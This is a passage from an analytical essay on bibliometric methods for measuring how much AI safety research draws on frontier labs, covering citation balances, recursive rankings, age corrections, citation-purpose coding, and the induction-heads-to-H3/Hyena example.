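Differences in topic don't seem to explain the gap. After accounting for topic, Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' papers had around a 9% chance of being in the most-cited 1%, compared with at most 1–2% for the universities' papers. But they did not adjust the citation totals for the papers' age, and an average can depend on a few famous papers.

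These totals aren't broken down by citing source, so they don't show who cites the labs' safety papers. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that there will be "strong interplays" between the companies and universities, which they did not explore. They also note that citation counts don't measure originality, and that universities often establish the ideas that companies then refine.

Most citations of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper probably come from outside safety research. The paper has roughly 13,000 citations, and even if all 2,328 conference safety papers cited it, they would account for only about 18% of them. Safety preprints and workshop papers would add more, but many of the other citations must come from people who use RLHF to make models more useful. The total is therefore poor evidence of how much safety researchers rely on OpenAI.

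Still, the study makes it unlikely that safety researchers ignore the labs. A few companies produce the most-cited papers on alignment, and people who write about alignment are probably among those citing them. The citation totals can't show whether lab papers make up 10% or 50% of safety researchers' references.

### Industry funding and citations

Gnewuch and colleagues studied 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, along with about 1.8 million references from AI papers and 2.3 million citations to them. They classified papers from 2018 to 2022 by the funders named in the acknowledgements.

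| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None recorded | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

These averages imply that industry-funded papers made up 10% of the papers but received 22% of the citations, a ratio of about 2.25. Yet the study's CPR for industry-funded papers rose above 1 only by 2021, and papers without recorded funding scored higher until 2022. The two results probably differ because CPR counts citations from AI papers, whereas the averages count citations from anywhere, so the choice of citing papers can matter as much as the baseline.

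Some of the study's other figures overstate the importance of industry funding. The study reports that 12% of industry-funded papers had high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. A group five times as large with the same spread of citations would have a higher h-index, but not five times higher, because a higher h-index also requires more citations per paper. Dividing by the number of papers therefore favours the smallest group, which here is industry. Industry still ranks first on the medians, which are a fairer comparison.

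The study also reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations, and concludes that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. In a simple linear relationship, the share is the square of the correlation, which is 1.8%.

Industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded papers more than average, with an ORCP of 2 percentage points. Because the average is taken over all three groups, including the industry-funded papers, it shrinks the gap by a third, and the difference from the other two groups is 3 points. Industry-funded papers are still the least insular of the three by this measure, since the other two groups have higher ORCPs for citing their own papers.

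The "greater insularity" in the title is therefore hard to justify from these scores alone. A ratio would have been more informative, though, because percentage points understate the preference for a small group. A rise from 10% to 13% is proportionally much larger than one from 50% to 53%.

For AI safety, the study suggests that company funding is associated with more citations and only a mild tendency to cite similar work. But funding is a poor proxy for affiliation, since the labs' own papers could fall into both of the groups being compared. For example, a paper by OpenAI staff who thank no funder probably counts as unfunded.

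### Citations between universities and companies

The study by Zhao and colleagues is the closest in design to the missing matrix because they classified papers by affiliation. They sorted 17,783 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2000 and 2022, along with the papers' references, into academic, company and joint work.

In every period, academic, company and joint papers each cited purely academic work in more than half of their references. The share going to joint papers has risen to about 30%, leaving less than 20% for papers written entirely by companies. If every joint paper counts fully as company work, companies could receive almost half of the references. But companies make up only 18% of the affiliations on the cited works, slightly less than their 20% on the conference papers. Claims about how much researchers cite industry are therefore hard to interpret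 unless they specify how joint papers are counted.

The balance of citations has moved towards companies. Academia's share of references rose until 2012, then fell as deep learning spread. Citations between company papers peaked around 2017, when Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

Zhao and colleagues also report that industry cites itself more than academia cites itself. They adapted their measure from *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which studied AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 and found an "industry bubble". For each group, the measure compares how often the group cites itself with how often all papers cite it, then subtracts one group's result from the other's.

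This method tends to make the smaller group look more insular. In the invented matrix, 52% of lab papers' references are to lab papers, compared with 32% of outside papers' references, a gap of 20 points. The average for all papers is 35%, close to the outside figure because outside papers make 85% of the references. Lab papers therefore cite their own group 17 points more than average, while outside papers cite theirs only 3 points more than average. Subtracting each group's difference from average in citing the other group doubles these figures to 34 and 6.

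With only two groups, a group's excess is always $(1-w)d$, where $w$ is its share of all references and $d$ is the gap in points. In Zhao and colleagues' data, academic papers outnumber company papers by more than eight to one, so even a modest gap would make industry look much more closed. Including joint papers complicates the arithmetic, but academia still dominates the average.

An odds ratio avoids the problem by giving one number for both groups:

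$$\frac{\text{lab to lab}\times\text{outside to outside}}{\text{lab to outside}\times\text{outside to lab}}=\frac{15{,}600\times115{,}600}{14{,}400\times54{,}400}=2.3$$

The odds that a reference is to a lab paper are 2.3 times as high in lab papers as in outside papers. This shows that the groups prefer their own work, but not which group is responsible for the difference. Both studies conclude that academics know the two literatures better than industry researchers do, but their measure can't establish that.

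Another result is more useful for safety. Zhao and colleagues found 642 papers that mention computing hardware such as GPUs, the chips used to train models, and treated these as work with high computing needs. These papers cited academic work less than others did, even after the researchers matched papers by year, number of authors, number of institutions, and length of reference list.

Safety research probably varies in the same way. The post *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* scores safety papers by how much they depended on progress in capabilities. The median was 3 for evaluations and benchmarks and 1 for theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason. The median was also higher among the most-cited quarter of papers than among safety papers overall, as was the share that depended on frontier progress (7.3% versus 2.7%).

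These scores measure dependence rather than citations, but they suggest two ways to improve the matrix. Each subfield should have its own row, since an average over theory and model testing may describe neither. The analyst should also weight every citing paper equally, because weighting papers by their own citations would probably make the field look more dependent on capabilities than it is.

### Citations and influence

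Lab papers may attract citations without changing what later researchers do. Chow and Poon's *Visibility Is Not Disruption* compared these two effects across 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021. It classified each paper as academic, industry or joint, and ranked it against others from the same year by its citations over five years and by its disruption index.

The disruption index measures whether later papers cite a work instead of the earlier research it builds on, or alongside it. If $a$ later papers cite only the work, $b$ cite both the work and its references, and $c$ cite only its references, the usual formula is

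$$D=\frac{a-b}{a+b+c}$$

If 60 papers cite only the new work, 20 cite only its references and 20 cite both, the index is 0.4. If 20 cite only the new work and 60 cite both, the index falls to −0.4, although the new work still has 80 citations.

| | Academic | Joint | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being in the top 10% by citations | 9.4% | 15.4% | 19.3% |
| Chance of being in the top 10% by disruption | 10.3% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

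Industry papers were about twice as likely as academic ones to be among the most cited, but less likely to be among the most disruptive. Liang and colleagues also found that company-only papers from 2015 were 74% more likely than academic-only papers to be among the most-cited 10%. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) found that joint papers received three times as many citations as university-only papers. Any field within AI will therefore probably seem to draw heavily on companies if its citations to their papers are compared with their share of all papers.

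The evidence on disruption conflicts. Liang and colleagues found that industry papers had an average disruption index 42% higher than academic papers did. They compared averages across conference papers, whereas Chow and Poon looked at the top tenth of a much broader set of AI articles and preprints, so both results could be right. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of studies, also lists work by Jurowetzki and colleagues on 1.7 million AI papers. They found that researchers produce less disruptive and less cited work as they spend more time in industry.

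Missing data can also distort the index. If a database lists none of a paper's references, $b$ and $c$ are both zero, and the paper gets the highest possible score if it has at least one citation.

The index could help interpret a large lab share in the flow matrix. If papers that cite a lab's safety method usually also cite the university work behind it, the lab has probably added to a shared line of research. If they cite only the lab, its work may have replaced the university work as the field's starting point, or authors may be citing the best-known version of an idea.

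## Ranking institutions as sources and sinks of knowledge

Analysts usually rank individual institutions by treating citations as trade. An institution exports knowledge when others cite its papers and imports knowledge when its papers cite theirs. An institution that exports more than it imports is a source, and one that imports more is a sink.

### Citations received and citations made

Börner, Penumarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Mapping the Diffusion of Information Among Major U.S. Research Institutions*, applied this idea to 47,073 papers published in the journal PNAS between 1982 and 2001. They assigned each paper to its first author's institution and kept the 500 most-cited U.S. institutions. Each institution counted as a producer when others cited it, a consumer when it cited others, and a self-consumer when it cited its own papers.

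Harvard was both the largest producer and the largest consumer. It received 16,531 citations from other institutions and made 13,552 to them. *Exploring the role and nature of interactions between Institutes* (2018) found the same pattern in India, where the top sources of knowledge were also top sinks. To allow for size, the analyst compares the two directions. If an institution receives $R$ citations from others and makes $M$ to them, its balance is

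$$b=\frac{R-M}{R+M}$$

A pure source scores +1 and a pure sink −1. Harvard's balance is +0.10. MIT received 7,033 citations and made 4,655, which gives it a balance of +0.20, so it was the stronger source for its size.

Börner and colleagues used a percentage instead, $100R/(R+M)$, and described 131 institutions below 40% as mostly producers and 71 above 60% as mostly consumers. With that formula the labels are backwards, because receiving more citations raises the percentage. MIT, their second-largest producer, would score 60%, right at the threshold for consumers. They may have reversed either the labels or the formula, so it's unclear whether there were more producers or consumers.

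Self-citations belong in a separate measure, because adding the same number to $R$ and $M$ pulls the balance towards zero. Suppose a lab receives 900 citations from others, makes 300 to them and cites itself 1,100 times. Its balance is +0.50 without the self-citations and +0.18 with them. Its self-consumption, the share of the citations it receives that come from its own papers, is 55%.

That share depends on what counts as part of the institution. Two of the three institutions that cited Harvard most were Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's, both teaching hospitals of Harvard's medical school. Counting them as part of Harvard would make their citations of it self-citations.

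Abramo, D'Angelo and Carloni (2019), in *The balance of knowledge flows*, drew up similar accounts for four countries, as if no others existed. They took papers from 2004 to 2008 and counted citations up to June 2017. The balances in this table come from their totals:

| | Received from the other three | Made to the other three | Difference | Balance | Self-consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
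| Netherlands | 195,708 | 163,350 | +32,358 | +0.09 | 74.5% |
| Israel | 82,440 | 75,488 | +6,952 | +0.04 | 66.6% |
| Italy | 186,677 | 217,718 | −31,041 | −0.08 | 85.9% |
| New Zealand | 34,969 | 43,238 | −8,269 | −0.11 | 71.0% |

Italy has the largest deficit, but New Zealand's is larger for its size. Italy's self-consumption is high, probably in part because it wrote about half of the papers. A lab that writes most of the papers on a topic will also cite itself a lot, because there is little else to cite.

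The four differences add up to zero, as they must in any closed group, so one member can be a source only if another is a sink. An analyst who compares a lab's reference lists with its Google Scholar citation total can't check for this balance. In Strauss and colleagues' data, the five companies' papers average 78 citations each. If those papers had 40 references each, the companies would score +0.32, but many of the citations would come from people whose own references nobody had counted.

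The way Abramo and colleagues assigned papers to countries would also distort a ranking of the labs. A country got credit for a paper only if at least half of the institutions on it were in that country. But when a paper cited foreign work, every country on it counted as an importer, however small its part. Under a similar rule, Google DeepMind, which led well under half of its safety papers, would lose credit for many joint papers but still count as an importer of the work they cite, so it would look more like a sink than it is.

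### Following knowledge past the first citation

A balance treats every citation as equal and ignores what happens after the first step. Zhang, Perra and colleagues (2013), in *Characterizing scientific production and consumption in Physics*, tried to improve on both points. They studied papers in the American Physical Society's journals from 1960 to 2009, by authors in 2,307 cities. For each year they measured a city's imbalance as

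$$\Delta S_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ji}-\sum_j w_{ij}}{S}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of citations from city $i$ to city $j$, and $S$ is the year's total for all cities. Dividing by $S$ makes years comparable but doesn't adjust for a city's size. A city that receives 1,000 citations and makes 900 gets the same score as one that receives 100 and makes none.

They then added two procedures, which are easier to follow with three invented institutions:

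| Citing institution | To lab | To university | To nonprofit | Total made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | – | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| University | 750 | – | 50 | 800 |
| Nonprofit | 150 | 350 | – | 500 |
| *Total received* | *900* | *600* | *100* | *1,600* |
| *Balance* | *+0.50* | *−0.14* | *−0.67* | |

The first procedure, the "knowledge diffusion proxy", traces where a source's knowledge ends up. It starts with the net flow between each pair of institutions. The university cites the lab 750 times and the lab cites the university 250 times, so a net 500 units of knowledge flow from the lab to the university. Another 100 flow from the lab to the nonprofit, and 300 from the university to the nonprofit.

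A unit of knowledge leaving the lab has a 5/6 chance of going to the university and a 1/6 chance of going straight to the nonprofit. The university takes in 500 units and passes on 300, so it absorbs an arriving unit with probability 0.4 and otherwise sends it on to the nonprofit. The university therefore absorbs $5/6\times0.4=1/3$ of the lab's exports and the nonprofit absorbs the other 2/3, although the nonprofit makes only a sixth of the citations to the lab.

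In the physics data, this procedure put Bratislava and Mainz among the ten main consumers of Boston's research in 2009, though neither was in the top ten by direct imbalance. It could be useful for safety research, where a small nonprofit may learn about the labs' methods through university papers. But it doesn't distinguish what each citation was for. If the nonprofit cites a university paper for a new proof, and that paper cites a lab's model for something else, the procedure may trace the proof back to the lab.

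The second procedure is a recursive ranking, in which a citation from a highly ranked institution is worth more. It adapts PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. Each institution starts with some credit and passes most of it to the institutions it cites, in proportion to the number of citations. They do the same with what they receive, and so on until the scores stop changing. If $M_j$ is the number of citations that institution $j$ makes, the final scores satisfy

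$$P_i=qz_i+(1-q)\sum_{j:\,M_j>0}\frac{w_{ji}}{M_j}P_j+(1-q)z_i\sum_{j:\,M_j=0}P_j$$

Here $z_i$ is institution $i$'s share of all papers, with joint papers split equally. Zhang and colleagues set $q$ at 0.15, so 15% of the credit is distributed in proportion to $z_i$ and 85% follows the citations. Institutions that make no citations have none for their credit to follow, so the last term distributes it in proportion to $z_i$ as well.

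Suppose the three invented institutions have written the same number of papers. The university then scores 0.44, the lab 0.43 and the nonprofit 0.13. The lab receives 50% more citations than the university, but their scores are nearly equal because the lab has a lot of credit to pass on and five sixths of the citations it makes go to the university.

The recursive ranking measures importance, so an institution can rank high and still be a sink. In 2009, Paris was seventh in the physics ranking and also the tenth-largest consumer. Suwon in South Korea was the fourth-largest producer but did not make the ranking's top 50.

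Some of the odder results may come from full counting, in which a citation between two papers is counted once for every pair of citing and cited cities. Zhang and colleagues say they split citations among the cities on a paper, but their averages imply about 5.2 million city-to-city citations in 2009, more than the 4.7 million citations between papers in the whole database. They seem to have used full counting instead, which would let a few very large collaborations determine which smaller cities look like sources or sinks.

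The broad findings are probably more reliable. Zhang and colleagues point out that other studies also found that the leading sources were major American cities. One of these was a 2013 analysis of the "scientific food web" by Mazloumian and colleagues, which used Web of Science.

### When the lab's references are missing

Suppose an analyst adds the invented lab's website papers to a database by hand and looks up who cites them, but doesn't add their reference lists. If the lab publishes only on its website, it will seem to cite nothing. Its balance will rise from +0.50 to +1.00, so it will appear to be a pure source only because the reference lists are missing.

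The other institutions' scores also change, because they lose their citations from the lab. The university now receives 350 citations instead of 600, and the nonprofit 50 instead of 100.

| Available data | Lab | University | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | +0.50 | −0.14 | −0.67 |
| Half of the lab's references missing | +0.71 | −0.25 | −0.74 |
| All of the lab's references missing | +1.00 | −0.39 | −0.82 |
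| Half of the lab's papers missing altogether | +0.50 | +0.06 | −0.70 |

The last row shows a different problem, in which the database has no record of half of the lab's papers. The analyst then loses both the citations to those papers and the citations they make. In this example the two losses are proportional, so the lab's balance stays the same. But the university loses half of its 750 citations to the lab and only 125 of the citations it receives. This turns the university from a sink into a source, and checking only the lab's score would not reveal the error.

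Recursive ranking doesn't solve the problem either. When all of the lab's references are missing, its score rises from 0.43 to 0.49 and the university's falls from 0.44 to 0.31, so the lab moves from a near tie to a clear lead. The nonprofit's score rises from 0.13 to 0.20, although it has lost half of its citations. The ranking now divides the lab's credit among institutions by their number of papers, which gives the nonprofit a larger share than the lab's citations did.

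The physics study has a milder form of this gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data have no citations to or from papers outside the society's journals, which probably affects most physics cities in much the same way. For AI safety, the gap is concentrated in the institutions the study is about. A ranking should therefore state what share of each institution's papers have a reference list in the data. If the share is 95% for universities and 40% for a lab, the analyst needs to extract the lab's references from its website or leave the lab out of the ranking.

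### Why a growing field looks like a sink

A yearly balance compares the references in an institution's new papers with that year's citations to everything it has ever published. A new institution cites many papers but has few older papers of its own for others to cite, so it will look like a sink even if its work is excellent.

Zhang and colleagues used this to explain why Chinese cities ranked among the largest consumers of physics. China's output had grown quickly, and its new papers had not had time to collect citations. Beijing was the largest consumer in both 2000 and 2005. By 2009 it had left the top 20, which included Lanzhou, Shanghai and Hefei. Tokyo was the largest consumer in 1990, had dropped out of the top 20 by 2005, and was fourth in the recursive ranking in 2009. These cases fit the explanation but don't prove it, since the research may also have improved.

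Safety research has grown much faster. About 91% of the 2,328 conference papers date from 2024 to 2026, so the field will look like a sink whatever its influence. A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that every 2026 paper at the three conferences has the same number of references, and that these go to randomly chosen conference papers from 2024. Safety's share of papers was 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026. Out of 10,000 references, safety papers would make 799 to papers on other subjects and receive 381 from them. The balance is

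$$\frac{381-799}{381+799}=-0.35$$

even though a safety paper is exactly as likely to attract a citation as any other paper. If the references all went to papers from 2022, when safety's share was 1.0%, the balance would be −0.81.

In the invented flow matrix used earlier, safety papers make 8,800 citations to capabilities papers and receive 3,800 from them, for a balance of −0.40. If the field were growing as fast as real safety research, growth alone could explain most of this imbalance, so the balance would be weak evidence that safety research draws on capabilities research far more than it contributes to it.

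Shrinking has the opposite effect, because an institution that publishes less makes fewer references while its old papers go on collecting citations. This may have happened in Yorktown Heights, the small New York town where IBM has its main research centre. In 1995 it was the third-largest producer in physics, but it had fallen from fifth in the recursive ranking in 1990 to 21st. By 2009 it was not among the top 20 producers. If the frontier labs publish less of their research, they may also look like purer sources for some years.

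Anthropic's score is subject to two opposing errors. The company was founded only in 2021, which should make it look like a sink, and it publishes much of its work on its own website, which can make it look like a source if the references are missing. These errors could cancel out, producing a plausible but meaningless score near zero.

Age also distorts recursive rankings. *Ranking nodes in growing networks* (2015) found that PageRank favoured old papers in citation data so strongly that a plain citation count was better at finding the important ones. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) explains that citations always point back in time, so a paper's credit can only move to older papers. The bias should be weaker for institutions, since an old university can cite a young lab. But the lab must have published something first, and an old university will have far more papers to cite.

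### Correcting for age and chance

The simplest correction is a fixed citation window, like the one used for the columns of a flow matrix. With a two-year window, a lab's 2024 papers are compared with a university's 2024 papers, and the university gets no advantage from its 2005 papers. Abramo and colleagues counted more than eight years of citations for even their newest papers, but safety research is too young for that.

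Another option is to compare each paper with others of about the same age. *Network-based ranking in social systems* (2020) describes a way to rescale scores so that neither their average nor their spread depends on age. If a paper's score is $p$, and papers of similar age have a mean score $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the rescaled score is

$$\frac{p-\mu}{\sigma}$$

*Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality* (2016) found that dividing scores by their mean alone left the ranking dependent on age, because the spread of scores relative to the mean changes as papers get older. It also got better results by comparing each paper with those published just before and after it than with all papers from the same calendar year. This matters for safety research, where the 2019 group would have nine papers and the 2026 group 999. To rank institutions, the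 analyst can rescale the papers' scores first and then average them for each institution, using fractional credit for joint papers.

These corrections make the citations received more comparable, but a fast-growing institution or field still makes many citations. Even if safety papers cited only work from the previous year, the calculation above would give the field a balance of −0.17. The analyst should therefore calculate the balance that growth alone would produce in each year and report the difference between it and the observed balance.

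Analysts should also avoid adding up raw citations over many years, because the later years will dominate. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) reports that the number of citations in all of science grows by about 5% a year, doubling every 13.6 years. Part of the growth comes from longer reference lists, which in *Nature* averaged 7 references per article in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. *The Memory of Science* (2016) shows that ignoring this inflation can seriously distort comparisons between researchers of different generations, and corrects for it with a deflation index, much as economists adjust old prices. The number of safety papers at the three conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025. Dividing each year's citations by that year's total, as Zhang and colleagues did, keeps the latest year from dominating.

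A comparison with a field of the same age is probably more convincing than any formula, because researchers don't choose references at random. A good match would be another machine-learning topic that was tiny at the same conferences in 2019 and has since grown at a similar rate. If safety has a balance of −0.40 and the other topic has −0.45, safety is not an unusually heavy importer. For institutions, the analyst could compare Anthropic with research groups that also started around 2021, rather than with Berkeley.

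Even among papers of the same age, some receive more citations for reasons that have little to do with the research. *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries* (Gomez, Herman and Parigi, 2022) compared citations between countries with the similarity of their papers' abstracts, using nearly 20 million papers. It found that the leading countries increasingly receive more citations than others doing similar research. An analyst could make the same comparison between labs and universities. If their abstracts from the same year are about equally similar to later safety papers, but the lab papers receive three times as many citations, part of the labs' rank as a source may be due to fame.

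A ranking also needs a range for each institution's position. Zhang and colleagues gave none, so it is hard to tell whether chance explains Suwon's change from eighth-largest consumer in 2000 to fourth-largest producer in 2009. The usual method is to draw papers at random from each institution's list, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as long as the original list. The analyst then recalculates every score and rank, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of each institution's ranks.

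Suppose the invented nonprofit has 20 papers with 25 outside references each, and one paper received 60 of its 100 citations. About 36% of the random samples will leave that paper out, and about a quarter will include it more than once. The balance of −0.67 then ranges from roughly −0.85 to −0.40. The nonprofit is still clearly a sink, but its rank is uncertain if several other institutions have scores in that range. Two institutions that regularly swap positions between samples should share a rank.

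Resampling can't detect missing data. If a lab has no reference lists in the database, it will score +1.00 in every sample, so the range will have zero width.

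## Working out what a citation stands for

The flow matrix and the rankings treat every citation as a sign that knowledge moved from the cited paper to the citing one, but researchers cite work for many reasons. To learn what safety researchers get from the labs, an analyst has to look at why they cite the labs' papers.

### Citations as evidence of influence

Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2004), in *Standing on Academic Shoulders*, used 18.8 million citations to measure influence among 110 American universities. They name four reasons to cite a paper: its ideas influenced the citing author, it helps to limit the problem, the citing author wants to refute it, or citing it might improve the chances of acceptance. They consider the first two the most likely to reflect influence. They assume that citations indicate influence on the whole, but conclude that citations measure it with error.

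*The Meaning of Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty, 2000) gives one estimate of the error, from a survey of inventors. About half of all patent citations matched no communication the inventors had noticed, though inventors still tended to rate heavily cited patents as more important. Citations in papers are probably more reliable, because examiners and attorneys often suggest patent citations, while researchers have to agree to every reference in their own papers.

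Errors that affect all cited papers equally distort a flow matrix very little. In the invented matrix, safety papers from outside the labs make 10,000 references, 4,000 of them to lab papers. If half the references to lab papers and half the references to other papers reflect no influence, the labs' share of the rest is still 40%. But if 60% of the references to lab papers and 40% of the others reflect no influence, the labs' share falls to $1{,}600/5{,}200=31\%$.

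An error in that direction is plausible, because authors who need a background reference tend to choose a famous paper. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2025. Works cited only as background had about 670 citations on average, compared with 322 for works that authors disagreed with or tried to improve on. The background works also averaged 26 authors. Many of the labs' best-known papers are similarly famous and have long author lists.

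Citations also miss some influence. Researchers learn from conversations, and they take knowledge with them when they change jobs. They also stop citing the source of an idea once the idea is common knowledge in the field.

### A coding scheme for references to the labs

An analyst can sort references by what the citing authors did with the work. Six purposes cover most of what a safety paper might want from a lab paper:

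| Purpose | Example in a safety paper | What the authors got from the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Idea built on | Extends a lab's theory of why models deceive | An idea |
| Method used | Trains a model with a lab's technique | A technique |
| Model tested | Checks whether a lab's model lies to users | A product |
| Dataset or tool | Runs a lab's benchmark | Materials |
| Background | Mentions that models are improving quickly | Little or nothing |
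| Criticism | Shows that a lab's safety test is unreliable | A claim to argue with |

A paper can cite the same work several times for different reasons. The simplest rule is to record the purpose that mattered most to the research. If a paper mentions a method in its introduction and then uses it in an experiment, the coder records "method used". The coder therefore needs the full text. Criticism should have its own category because a paper can engage heavily with the labs' work without agreeing with it.

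"Model tested" is the category most likely to mislead. Suppose a university team tests five commercial models for deception and cites the technical report for each. The team depended on the companies for the models, but it may have used no ideas from the reports, which often leave out how the company trained the model. Some of this dependence is circular, since nobody would need to test a lab's model for deception if the lab had not built it.

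These citations still matter to the dispute over frontier models because Anthropic's argument is mostly about access to models, and the citations are evidence that safety researchers use the labs' products. To find out whether researchers need the newest models, the coder should also record each model's age, whether anyone can download it, and any stated reason for choosing it. A team studying how one particular model behaves needs that model, but a team studying deception in general might get the same result from an older or openly available one.

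Here is one way the 4,000 references to the labs in the invented matrix might divide:

| Purpose | To lab safety | To lab capabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea built on | 250 | 100 | 350 |
| Method used | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Model tested | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Dataset or tool | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Background | 700 | 950 | 1,650 |
| Criticism | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| *Total* | *1,500* | *2,500* | *4,000* |

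Most of the references go to the labs' capabilities papers, but most of the references made for ideas and methods (500 of 850) go to their safety papers. In this example, safety researchers mainly use the capabilities teams' products and the safety teams' ideas.

The analyst has to code the other 6,000 references as well. If 2,400 of them are for ideas and methods, the labs supply $850/3{,}250=26\%$ of the ideas and methods that outside safety researchers cite, well below their 40% share of all references. A team that tests ten models may add ten references to the total, so it also helps to measure the share of safety papers that cite a lab for at least one idea or method.

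### Coding with a language model

Reading 10,000 citing sentences by hand is tedious, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label citations as supporting, contrasting or mentioning, based on the citing sentence, the sentences around it, the section heading and the paper's title. Of the human-written citations, it labelled 21% as supporting, 19% as contrasting and 60% as mentioning.

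The model's labels matched the majority view of three human annotators with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. If the human labels were split in the same proportions as the model's, chance agreement would be 44%, and the model and the annotators would have agreed on about 78% of citations. That agreement is high enough for comparing large groups of papers but too low to establish what any one citation means.

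Agreement on the six purposes could well be lower, since three labels are easier to tell apart than six. The three labels also don't match the six purposes. "Supporting" covers both evidence and methods, and "contrasting" includes any baseline that researchers try to beat, even without criticism. "Model tested" may be among the easier purposes to recognise, because these papers usually list the models in a table or the experiments section.

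An analyst could improve on a general prompt by giving the model labelled examples. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) tested open general-purpose models with examples in the prompt and with extra training on a small labelled set. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025) extracted 20,026 citations from 723 computer science articles and prepared 2,650 labelled sentences in five classes. Labelling a similar number of sentences from safety papers would be manageable.

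The labelled examples also let the analyst correct the totals. Suppose the model recognises a share $h$ of the references that really are for ideas, and wrongly gives that label to a share $f$ of the rest. If it labels a share $o$ of all references as ideas, the true share is

$$t=\frac{o-f}{h-f}$$

With $h=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, an observed share of 18% means a true share of 10%. The analyst should estimate the error rates separately for references to labs and to other institutions. If the model is more likely to misclassify a background mention as real influence when the cited paper is a famous lab paper, using one rate for both would exaggerate the labs' importance.

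Language models also write citations now, which could change what citations mean. Liu and colleagues removed the citing sentences from their 1,746 papers and had six models fill the gaps. Depending on the model, 11% to 17% of the new sentences were contrasting, compared with 19% of the originals. The models also chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the works people had chosen for the same purpose.

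If safety researchers let models draft their related-work sections, famous lab papers will probably be cited more often even if nobody uses them more. A rise in the labs' share of citations since about 2023 could partly reflect this. Citations for ideas and methods that researchers used in their experiments should be less affected than background citations, which is another reason to count the two kinds separately.

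### Induction heads and the H3 and Hyena papers

Some knowledge also flows out of safety research. The example that safety researchers discuss most began with interpretability work at Anthropic. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues, studied induction heads, small components of a language model that complete repeated patterns. When "Harry" appears again after "Harry Potter", an induction head finds the earlier "Harry" and makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next. The paper presented evidence that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training.

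Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), at Stanford and the University at Buffalo, used this work to design a new architecture in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. Transformers compare each token (a word or part of a word) with all the earlier ones, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models carry forward a running summary instead, which takes less computation for long texts. But they were worse at language, and the researchers wanted to know why.

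To find out, they gave small models two artificial tasks. They credit these tasks to Olsson and colleagues and describe them as "proposed as a mechanistic basis for in-context learning". In the induction task, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the text. In associative recall, it receives pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", followed by "a", and has to output "2".

Existing state space models did badly on both, and Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities: remembering a token after a particular event, and comparing tokens across the text. They designed a layer called H3 to supply both. In simplified form, its output is

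$$Q\odot\text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K)\odot V\big)$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three transformed copies of the input and $\odot$ means multiplying them element by element. The shift part remembers the most recent tokens. When the previous token was "a", the first multiplication lets the current token, "2", through to the diagonal part, which can store it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication releases the "2".

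| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. H3 closed most of the gap with the Transformer, which suggests that the weakness found with the tasks was real. But the tasks were an imperfect guide, because S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both and was slightly worse at predicting real text.

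A version of H3 with two ordinary attention layers, the layers a Transformer uses to compare tokens, did better than the Transformer, at 19.6. But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers did almost as well, at 19.8, so most of that success probably came from combining the two kinds of layer rather than from the design that the induction work had inspired.

In a blog post about *H3* (2023), Fu, Dao and colleagues describe the paper's layer as "designed explicitly to solve associative recall". Their citation of Anthropic's paper belongs under "idea built on" in the coding scheme, because they took from it a diagnosis of what makes attention useful, along with tests for it. The layer itself was not taken from Anthropic's paper. It combines earlier state space models with linear attention, a form of attention from 2020 that needs less computation.

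Part of the diagnosis was older too. Fu and colleagues cite a different source for the associative recall task. *Zoology* (2023), a later study of how well efficient models recall information, traces work on associative recall back to 1969.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) took the approach further. It used recall and induction tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" to identify three properties a replacement for attention should have, and added harder versions of the tasks. At 335 million parameters, the Hyena model matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. The acknowledgements name Olsson and colleagues among the researchers without whom the work "would not have been possible", though acknowledgements tend to overstate such debts.

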